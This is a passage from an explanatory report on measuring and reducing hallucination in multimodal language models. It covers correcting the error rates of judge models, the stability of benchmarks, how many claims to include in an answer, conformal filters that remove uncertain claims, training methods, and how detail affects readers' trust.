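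The judge correctly flagged 220 of the 281 replies that contained a contradiction (78.3% sensitivity) and passed 592 of the 719 that did not (82.3% specificity). Of the 347 replies it flagged, only 63.4% contained a contradiction. Because it flagged more replies than were contradictory, it would raise the measured hallucination rate of a typical model in this sample from 28% to 35%.

### Correcting for known errors

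Epidemiologists have the same problem when an imperfect test measures how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. With a contradiction as the event to detect, the judge's flags come from two sources, real contradictions that it catches and clean replies that it flags by mistake:

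Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge flagged 35.3% of GPT-5's replies. The corrected rate is (0.353 + 0.823 − 1) ÷ (0.783 + 0.823 − 1) = 0.176 ÷ 0.606, or about 29%.

| Model | Replies flagged | Corrected rate | Share of flags that are right |
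|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.3% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.2% | 39% | 74% |
| Grok 4 | 68.0% | 83% | 96% |

The correction lowers two of the rates and raises the third. With these error rates, the judge's false alarms outnumber the contradictions it misses until the true rate reaches about 45%, because there are more clean replies to flag wrongly. Above that, it misses more than it falsely flags. The last column, calculated from the corrected rates, shows that a flag on a Grok 4 reply is much more trustworthy than one on a GPT-5 reply, even though the judge is the same.

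The correction divides every difference between models by 0.606, so the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grows from 6 points to nearly 10. It can't change the models' order as long as the same error rates apply to all of them.

These corrected rates look more precise than they are because Cheng and colleagues published the judge's error rates without margins of error. If the validation had used 200 replies, for example, the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would put GPT-5's true rate between about 19% and 39%. Even with 1,000 replies, the margin would be nearly six points either way.

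The correction is unreliable when there are very few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to a film catalogue where people had found only three invented titles, too few to estimate one of the two error rates. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

### When the judge is harder on some models

The corrected figures for GPT-5, Gemini and Grok assume that the judge makes the same errors on all three. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when one model is right much more often than the models in the validation sample. But this holds only if the judge's chance of a mistake depends solely on whether the answer is right. A judge could easily violate this condition, for example by missing a wrong date in a long reply that it would catch in a short one, or by marking false claims correct more often when they are stated confidently.

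*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses text-only questions with known correct answers to show that a judge model can be less reliable on one model's answers than on another's. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's.

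| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ instead starts from human labels on some of a model's own answers, then adjusts the estimate using the judge's verdicts on the others. It put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true value.

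To anticipate this problem, Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each model. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Similar J values don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models performed almost equally well and the data didn't rule out equal J values, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points.

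The FACTS judge has a J of 0.61 for contradictions, so its corrected rates are less fragile than those for biology. Its Coverage figures are more worrying. In the validation, the judge passed only 64.2% of the replies that people thought covered enough (if "positive" means a pass here, as it does for No-Contradiction). At that rate, it would be expected to pass at most 64.2% of any model's replies, even if all were complete. Yet it passed 67.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 68.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The Rogan-Gladen correction would put their true coverage at 107% and 109%.

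Those values are impossible, so the validation figures can't be accurate for the judge's performance on Gemini's replies. Either the judge passes these replies more readily than those in the validation sample, or the sample was too small to measure its error rates well. In both cases, the same figures are a weak basis for correcting the contradiction rates.

A judge may make unequal errors because it favours models from its own developer, but this doesn't always happen. The judge in the catalogue study came from the same company as one of the four models it graded. It underestimated that model's rate by 4.1 points and the others' by 3.9.

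### False alarms and length

Longer answers can also be more likely to fail wrongly, because a judge's false alarms add up over many sentences just as real errors do. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, independently of each other, and an answer fails if any sentence is flagged. A model that never made a mistake would then get a hallucination rate of 18% (1 − 0.98^10) if it wrote ten sentences per answer, and 45% (1 − 0.98^30) if it wrote thirty.

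The FACTS judge wrongly flagged 17.7% of clean replies. A false alarm rate of just under 2% per sentence would produce that figure if those replies averaged ten sentences. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's clean replies averaged fifteen sentences, the judge would wrongly flag 26% of them. Assuming the judge's sensitivity stayed the same, Gemini's corrected contradiction rate would then be 29%, equal to GPT-5's. A difference of five sentences could therefore explain the whole gap between the two models, but the published scores don't show whether their replies differ in length.

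False alarms accumulate as answers get longer, which affects any test that fails a whole answer for one error. This could also help explain why length predicts hallucination when a program labels the answers. Factual precision is safer because a 2% false alarm rate per claim lowers the score by about two points whether the answer makes ten claims or a hundred. Accumulating false alarms therefore can't explain why GPT-4o's longer biographies had lower precision, though more frequent mistakes on obscure details still could.

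### Why 3,000 claims are not 3,000 samples

Checking claims one by one can make a small study look more precise than it is. A hundred answers with 30 claims each give 3,000 verdicts, but these verdicts are not independent, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. For example, misidentifying one bridge can lead to four false claims.

Statisticians measure this with the within-answer correlation, which is 0 if claims in the same answer are no more alike than claims in different answers, and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. The number of independent claims that would carry as much information is:

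Effective number of claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation)

With 30 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 3,000 claims provide about as much information as 770 independent ones. If 90% of them are true, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.1.

Adding answers helps more than lengthening them. Doubling each answer's length to 60 claims raises the effective number of claims only from about 770 to 870, and no length could raise it above 1,000. Doubling the number of answers instead raises it to about 1,540.

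The same formula gives a rough check on the length experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where precision fell by 4 points in biographies of 183 people and by 1.2 points in descriptions of 140 other subjects. If a short answer contains 15 claims, a long one contains 75, and the correlation is 0.1, the margins of error on the two drops are about 1.9 and 1.3 points. The drop for biographies is then clearly larger than chance would produce, while the drop for other subjects is borderline. The true margins are probably somewhat narrower, because the short and long answers covered the same subjects.

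The cluster bootstrap is a simple way to get realistic margins of error. Researchers randomly draw whole answers, with all their claims, rather than individual claims, and recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the scores shows the uncertainty. Niwa and colleagues resampled whole questions in this way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to compare comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers, and resampled whole papers. In each repetition, it also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity within their own uncertainty before applying the Rogan-Gladen correction. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty about both the sample of papers and the judge's accuracy, but the method still assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every pair of comments.

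### Do benchmarks give stable results?

A benchmark should rank models the same way if someone repeats it or rewords its questions, and its ranking should match one based on human grading. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested six multimodal hallucination benchmarks on 20 versions of older open models, then added its own benchmark, HQH. The table shows the correlation between the models' original scores and their scores under each check.

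| Benchmark | Task | Repeated | Reworded | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | image descriptions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | image descriptions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | open questions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | open questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
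| HQH | open questions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The yes/no tests are almost perfectly repeatable, but rewording the questions changed the results because it reversed the right answer, and some models tend to say "yes" whatever the question. Otter said "yes" to 76% of the original POPE questions and 80% of the reversed ones, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. The reference answers were also flawed. Yan and colleagues checked a sample of POPE's items by hand and found that 16% were invalid.

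Description tests failed the rewording check because the prompt's wording changed the length of the answers, and the hallucination rate changed with it. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the average answer from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and the share of objects it named that were not in the image fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. Otter's average answer grew from 47 words to 63, and its share rose from 10.2% to 12.8%. The two prompts mean the same thing, so a ranking based on either one partly reflects how much each model writes in response to that wording.

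MMHal and GAVIE ask a judge model for an overall hallucination score. HQH instead asks the judge to decide whether the main answer matches the reference and to count any additional false claims. These narrower tasks seem to work better, and they catch errors that a short-answer grader would ignore. For example, GLM-4V-9B got slightly fewer main answers wrong than GPT-4o (32.1% against 33%), but it added twice as many false claims, so 42.2% of its replies contained an error, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's.

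The comparison comes from HQH's own paper, and the benchmark's questions are about what an image shows, not outside knowledge. A high correlation with human grading also doesn't show that a judge's scores are accurate. If a judge had the same error rates on every model, as the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes, its scores would correlate almost perfectly with the true rates even if every score were wrong by ten points. The models in this study also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among today's leading models.

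### What to report

Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing scores from a judge model state whether the scores are raw or corrected and, if corrected, by which method. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error, the number of human labels used to estimate them, and whether the labelled answers came from the same models that the judge then graded. It should also explain what any confidence interval covers, because one that covers only the choice of test questions leaves out the uncertainty about the judge.

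Lee and colleagues suggest dividing a labelling budget by first labelling about ten right and ten wrong answers, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. Comparing models requires labels from each of them, which is expensive. Fiedler accepts a shared set of labels only after a check that the judge treats the models alike. If the check fails, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable number.

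By these standards, the FACTS Multimodal paper does better than many. It reports its judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the correction requires. But it pools them across all the models, and its leaderboard ranks models by raw scores. The published margins of three to four points probably leave out the judge's mistakes, which would make them too narrow.

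## How much detail to give

When a model has low confidence in a claim, its answer can state the claim anyway, hedge it, make it less precise, or leave it out. The best choice depends on how likely the claim is to be right and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

### When a claim is worth including

Suppose each right claim earns an answer 1 point and each wrong one costs it c points. By the arithmetic that Kalai and colleagues apply to whole answers, a claim with probability p of being right is then worth including when:

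p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The claim should therefore be more than 50% likely to be right if c is 1, 75% if c is 3, and 90% if c is 9.

In this invented example, a model has ten things to say about a photo of the Marrowick Bridge:

| Claim | Probability of being right |
|---|---|
| It is a steel arch | 99% |
| It is green | 98% |
| It is the Marrowick Bridge | 95% |
| It opened in 1931 | 92% |
| Henrik Sall designed it | 85% |
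| It is 420 metres long | 78% |
| It replaced a ferry | 70% |
| A local firm built it | 60% |
| Construction took four years | 45% |
| The mayor opened it | 30% |

The answer gets shorter as errors become more costly:

| Cost of a wrong claim | Claims included | Expected errors | Expected score | Expected score with all ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
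| 9 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | −14.8 |

When the penalty for an error is small, the model loses little by including every detail. At a penalty of 9, it should give only the material, the colour, the name and the year.

The model recalls the opening year from the bridge's name, so the year can hardly be more certain than the name. If the model has a 95% chance of naming the right bridge and a 97% chance of then knowing its opening year, the year has about a 92% chance of being correct. If a blurred photo lowered the chance of naming the right bridge to 80%, the chance for the year would fall to about 78%, and the other facts recalled from the name would also become less certain. With an error penalty of 9, the model could then say only that the bridge is a green steel arch. Doubt about what the picture shows therefore shortens an answer more than doubt about any single fact does.

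Claims also differ in value. If a right claim is worth v points instead of 1, the threshold becomes c ÷ (v + c). A user who asked how long the bridge is might value the length at 3 points. If the penalty for a wrong claim is 9 points, the threshold for the length would drop from 90% to 75%, and the model should include it.

### Can a model's confidence be trusted?

The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims it is 90% sure of are right. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each claim in a group, but only 70% of them are right. If a right claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the model would include them all and lose 2 points per claim on average.

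Both the text-only models that Wei and colleagues tested and the multimodal models on WorldVQA overstated their confidence in whole answers to short questions. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) compared two signals of confidence in separate claims about images, using five open multimodal models. The first is how probable the model finds the words of the claim. The second is the probability it gives to "Yes" versus "No" when it is shown the image and the claim and asked whether the claim is true.

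The probability of the words was a poor predictor of whether a claim was true. Its AUC (here, the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across models and tasks. The probability of "Yes" was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.82.

An AUC measures whether true claims rank above false ones, but not whether the probabilities match how often the claims are true. The published figures allow a rough check of this. When LLaVA-1.5 described everyday scenes, about two thirds of its claims were true, yet it gave "Yes" an average probability of about 79%. For the newer Qwen3-VL 8B, both figures were about 92%. This is encouraging, but matching averages can hide large errors in both directions, and Qwen3-VL still gave its false claims an average probability of 77%. With an average that high, false claims would often pass a threshold of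 75%.

All these claims were about what the images showed. A model that is well calibrated about whether a boat is in the picture could still be badly calibrated about when a bridge opened.

### Stopping at the family

A model can often make a claim less precise instead of dropping it. The FACTS Multimodal reply that gave a butterfly's genus as *Thymelicus* instead of *Racta* also placed it in the family Hesperiidae, the skippers, which Cheng and colleagues list as a fact in their rubric. If the model had named only the family, its answer would have been true, but it would not have answered the question and would still have failed on Coverage, because the genus was the only essential fact.

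Whether the model should name only the family depends on how useful the family is to the user. Suppose the model is 95% sure of the family and 60% sure of the genus, and that a correct genus earns 1 point but a correct family only 0.3. Naming the genus is better on average if the penalty for an error is less than 0.9 points. Between 0.9 and 5.7 points, naming only the family is better, and above 5.7 the model should name neither.

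Scoring such answers takes more than right and wrong. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, place the model's answer and the correct label in a tree of categories, then compare the paths that lead to them from the top:

Hierarchical precision = shared levels ÷ levels in the answer's path

Hierarchical recall = shared levels ÷ levels in the correct label's path

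For example, calling a train "a mode of transport" gets a precision of 1 because nothing in it is false, and a recall of 0.75 because it is vague. The table applies the formulas to the butterfly, using a simplified tree with six levels: animals, arthropods, insects, butterflies and moths, skippers, and the genus.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racta* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
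| A skipper | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| *Thymelicus* | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| An insect | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The harmonic mean ranks the wrong genus above "an insect", even though "an insect" is true. That ranking is reasonable for measuring how close a model came to the right answer, but not for measuring hallucination. Only the precision column separates the false answer from the true ones. In one of the paper's illustrations, the name of a French château scores 0.83 on both measures for a picture of Stirling Castle. "Pellan Bridge" would presumably score about as well for a photo of the Marrowick Bridge, even though the year, designer and length given after the name would all be false.

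Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for more or less specific answers. Larger commercial models followed these prompts better than smaller open models did.

A less precise answer isn't always safe. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models to identify organisms at several levels. On average, the models got the phylum right 72.5% of the time, the family 38.2%, the genus 24.7% and the full scientific name 12.3%. Even if they had named the family instead of the genus, they would have been wrong more often than right. Of these four levels, only the phylum was usually correct, and for a butterfly that means "arthropod", a group that also includes crabs and spiders. A model that gave coarse answers only when it was unsure could do better than these averages suggest, if its confidence were a good enough guide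 to whether it was right.

The same idea applies to dates. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) accepts both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" as Barack Obama's date of birth, and scores answers on how informative they are as well as whether they are right. In its text-only tests, models tended to give specific answers that were often wrong. A method that matches the level of detail to the model's uncertainty raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for rarely mentioned subjects. Part of that gain is automatic, since "1961" is right whenever "August 4, 1961" is, but the gain also shows that the models had more correct information than their wrong answers suggested. If a model answered 1931, 1931, 1933 and 1934 when asked repeatedly what year the Marrowick Bridge opened, "the early 1930s" would give the information those answers share without inventing a year, though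 SimpleQA would mark it "not attempted".

### Filtering claims with a guarantee

The inclusion rule fails if the model's confidence is wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid this problem by setting the threshold from labelled examples. Their method, tested on text-only answers from GPT-4, has five steps:

1. Split an answer into claims and score each one. In their most promising version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same prompt, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that repeat it.
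2. Do the same for a set of example answers, and have people label each claim in them as true or false.
3. For each example, find the lowest threshold that removes all of its false claims.
4. Put these thresholds in order and choose one that is high enough for the target share of answers.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold and join the rest into a text.

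Suppose nine example answers need thresholds of 10, 25, 30, 40, 50, 55, 65, 75 and 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the target is that 80% of filtered answers contain no false claim. With n examples, the method uses the threshold in position (n + 1) × 80%, rounded up. Here that is the eighth threshold, 75.

The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the examples. If it does, the threshold that its answer needs is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten thresholds. In eight of the ten cases it is no higher than 75, so a filter set at 75 removes every false claim. With probabilities as scores, this filter would keep the first six of the ten claims about the Marrowick Bridge.

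The scores don't have to be calibrated, or even be probabilities. The guarantee still holds with bad scores, but the filter deletes more true claims to meet it.

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, and removed about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of answers without a false claim rose by about 15 points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations, but it still covers his career at *The Globe and Mail* and his books, and reads like a useful short biography.

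These figures come from only 50 prompts per task, and the results depended on which examples the researchers used to set the threshold. When they repeatedly split the prompts in half at random, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. If two thirds of the questions are about famous bridges and 95% of those answers are free of errors, an 80% target is met even if only half of the answers about obscure bridges are. A score based on repetition also can't be used to detect a recognition error that the model makes every time. A model that mistakes the Marrowick Bridge for the Pellan Bridge in all six answers will repeat "1958" each time, and the claim will pass with the highest possible score.

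### What the filter deletes

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, extended the method to images under the name ConfLVLM. Their main score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. In 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of everyday scenes, at least one claim was false. After filtering, the figure was 10%. (The paper's abstract calls these shares of claims, but its results section makes clear that they are shares of answers.)

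Much of that improvement comes from answers left empty, which count as error-free. IntroConformal, by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, uses the probability of "Yes" as its score and loses less. The first two rows below are published figures for LLaVA-1.5, and the other two are calculated from the published results.

| | ConfLVLM | IntroConformal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers left empty | 57% | 25% |
| Answers with a false claim | 10% | 9% |
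| Answers with a false claim, of those not empty | 23% | 12% |
| True claims deleted | about 90% | about 70% |

Nearly one in four non-empty answers from ConfLVLM would therefore contain an error, rather than one in ten. To remove 95% of the false claims, the filter also deleted about 90% of the true ones. This is a far worse tradeoff than Mohri and Hashimoto got with biographies, where half of all claims survived.

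Better models lose less of their answers to filtering. With Qwen3-VL 8B, IntroConformal left no answers empty, though it still deleted roughly half of the true claims. Its guarantee is also looser than that of ConfLVLM, which aims for answers with no errors. IntroConformal limits the average share of false claims left in an answer to 17% in these tests.

Neither paper tests knowledge questions. ConfLVLM's other tasks were chest X-ray reports and invoices. IntroConformal comes closest with descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, where it removed every claim from 78% of LLaVA-1.5's answers but 8% of those from another small model, Phi-3.5-Vision. CLIP would be unreliable for checking the Marrowick Bridge's opening year, because a photo of the bridge looks the same whether it opened in 1931 or 1937. A filter for such answers would need one score for what the image shows, another for the recalled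 facts, and labelled examples that include both.

### Fewer errors at the same length

Filtering removes errors after the model has made them, while training can make them rarer without shortening the answer. The largest recent reduction comes from INFUSE, a training method that Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) tested on three open models in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*.

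INFUSE is based on the observation that small changes to an image, such as hiding parts of it, can greatly change a model's internal representation of it, and that hallucinations rise at the same time. It trains the model to be less sensitive to such changes, using 2,000 images that each come with a corrected answer and a hallucinated one. In the first stage, the researchers make 100 versions of every image with 97% of its patches hidden, and pull the representation of the full image towards the average for these versions. They also pull the representation of the model's own answer towards the corrected answer and away from the hallucinated ones. The second stage brings the representations of images and their correct descriptions closer together. The trained model answers as quickly as before.

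The table shows the share of descriptions that contained a hallucination, before and after training, on two sets of images.

| Model | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46.3% → 5.1% | 36.4% → 28.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 14.1% → 4.9% | 48.6% → 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 11.1% → 4.1% | 26.5% → 13.0% |

The fall from 46.3% to 5.1% is the most striking result, but the same model improved far less on AMBER. The other two models' rates fell by about half to two thirds on both tests, which is probably a better guide to the method's effect.

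Answer length hardly changed where the paper allows a comparison. LLaVA-1.6 averaged 164 tokens on Object HalBench both before and after training. The trained LLaVA-1.5 averaged 162, but the table of lengths omits the original model, so the evidence that length stayed the same is weakest for the model whose hallucination rate fell most.

Answers of the same length can also differ in how much they cover. The share of real objects that LLaVA-1.6 mentioned fell from 55.0% to 51.1% on Object HalBench but rose from 61.0% to 68.1% on AMBER. CHiP, a rival training method that the researchers ran on the same data, cut LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 5.8%, but the model's answers shrank to 151 tokens and mentioned only 49.0% of the objects. Some of CHiP's improvement may therefore come from shorter, less detailed answers.

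Han and colleagues used the short yes/no questions described earlier to train LLaVA-1.5. The model wrote several descriptions of each image, answered a question about each detail in them, and learned to prefer the descriptions whose details it confirmed. The share of its AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. Rewarding descriptions with few rejected details could also teach a model to mention fewer details, so results like this need to be read together with the descriptions' length and coverage.

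None of this has been shown for questions that need outside knowledge. The INFUSE tests cover objects, attributes, charts, maps and text in images. Steadier representations might well help a model tell the Marrowick Bridge from the Pellan Bridge, which would prevent a group of false claims. But they can't supply an opening year that the model never learned, and a model that names the bridge more reliably might still state a guessed year just as readily.

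### What detail does to readers

An answer's length can also change how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), participants read text-only models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, along with explanations the models had written, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

When participants read ordinary explanations, they were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

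In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, even though the answer itself was the same at every length. The longer explanations didn't help people judge whether it was correct. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies.

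Other kinds of supporting text can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims with a model's explanation or retrieved passages averaged above 0.6 out of 1 in confidence even when they were wrong. People without such help had low confidence throughout. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

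These studies used text. Adding a photo might change the result, because people can check some claims against it, though not an opening year. If a long answer makes readers more likely to believe a wrong year, the error does more harm, so the cost c in the inclusion rule should be higher for long answers than for short ones.

A model can keep an uncertain detail by hedging it. Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" lowered people's trust and "I am sure" raised it. When they selected only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at judging whether the answers were right. This was a simulation from existing data, so it doesn't show how people would react to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence. But it suggests that a hedge makes an error less harmful. If "it may be about 420 metres long"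 reduces the penalty for a wrong length from 9 to 3, the threshold for including the length falls from 90% to 75%, and a claim that is 78% likely to be right can stay in.

### What a short answer takes away

The points system above treats omitted claims as harmless, but omissions often do harm. Someone writing a guidebook needs the bridge's designer and length, and has to look elsewhere if the answer gives only its name. Cheng and colleagues score Coverage because a reply has to be complete enough to help. Very short answers can also cause errors, as Phare found when models had no room to correct a false premise.

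Detail can also make an answer easier to check, since a reader can look up a bridge's opening year but not a vague remark about its history. Steyvers and colleagues told the participants who judged trivia answers not to look anything up, so their experiment couldn't measure this benefit.

The butterfly reply shows how it might work. The model named the wrong genus and then suggested two European species, adding false claims that a claim-by-claim score would rightly count. But the mention of European species would have given a user who had photographed the butterfly in Costa Rica good reason to doubt the identification, which the single word "*Thymelicus*" would not have done.
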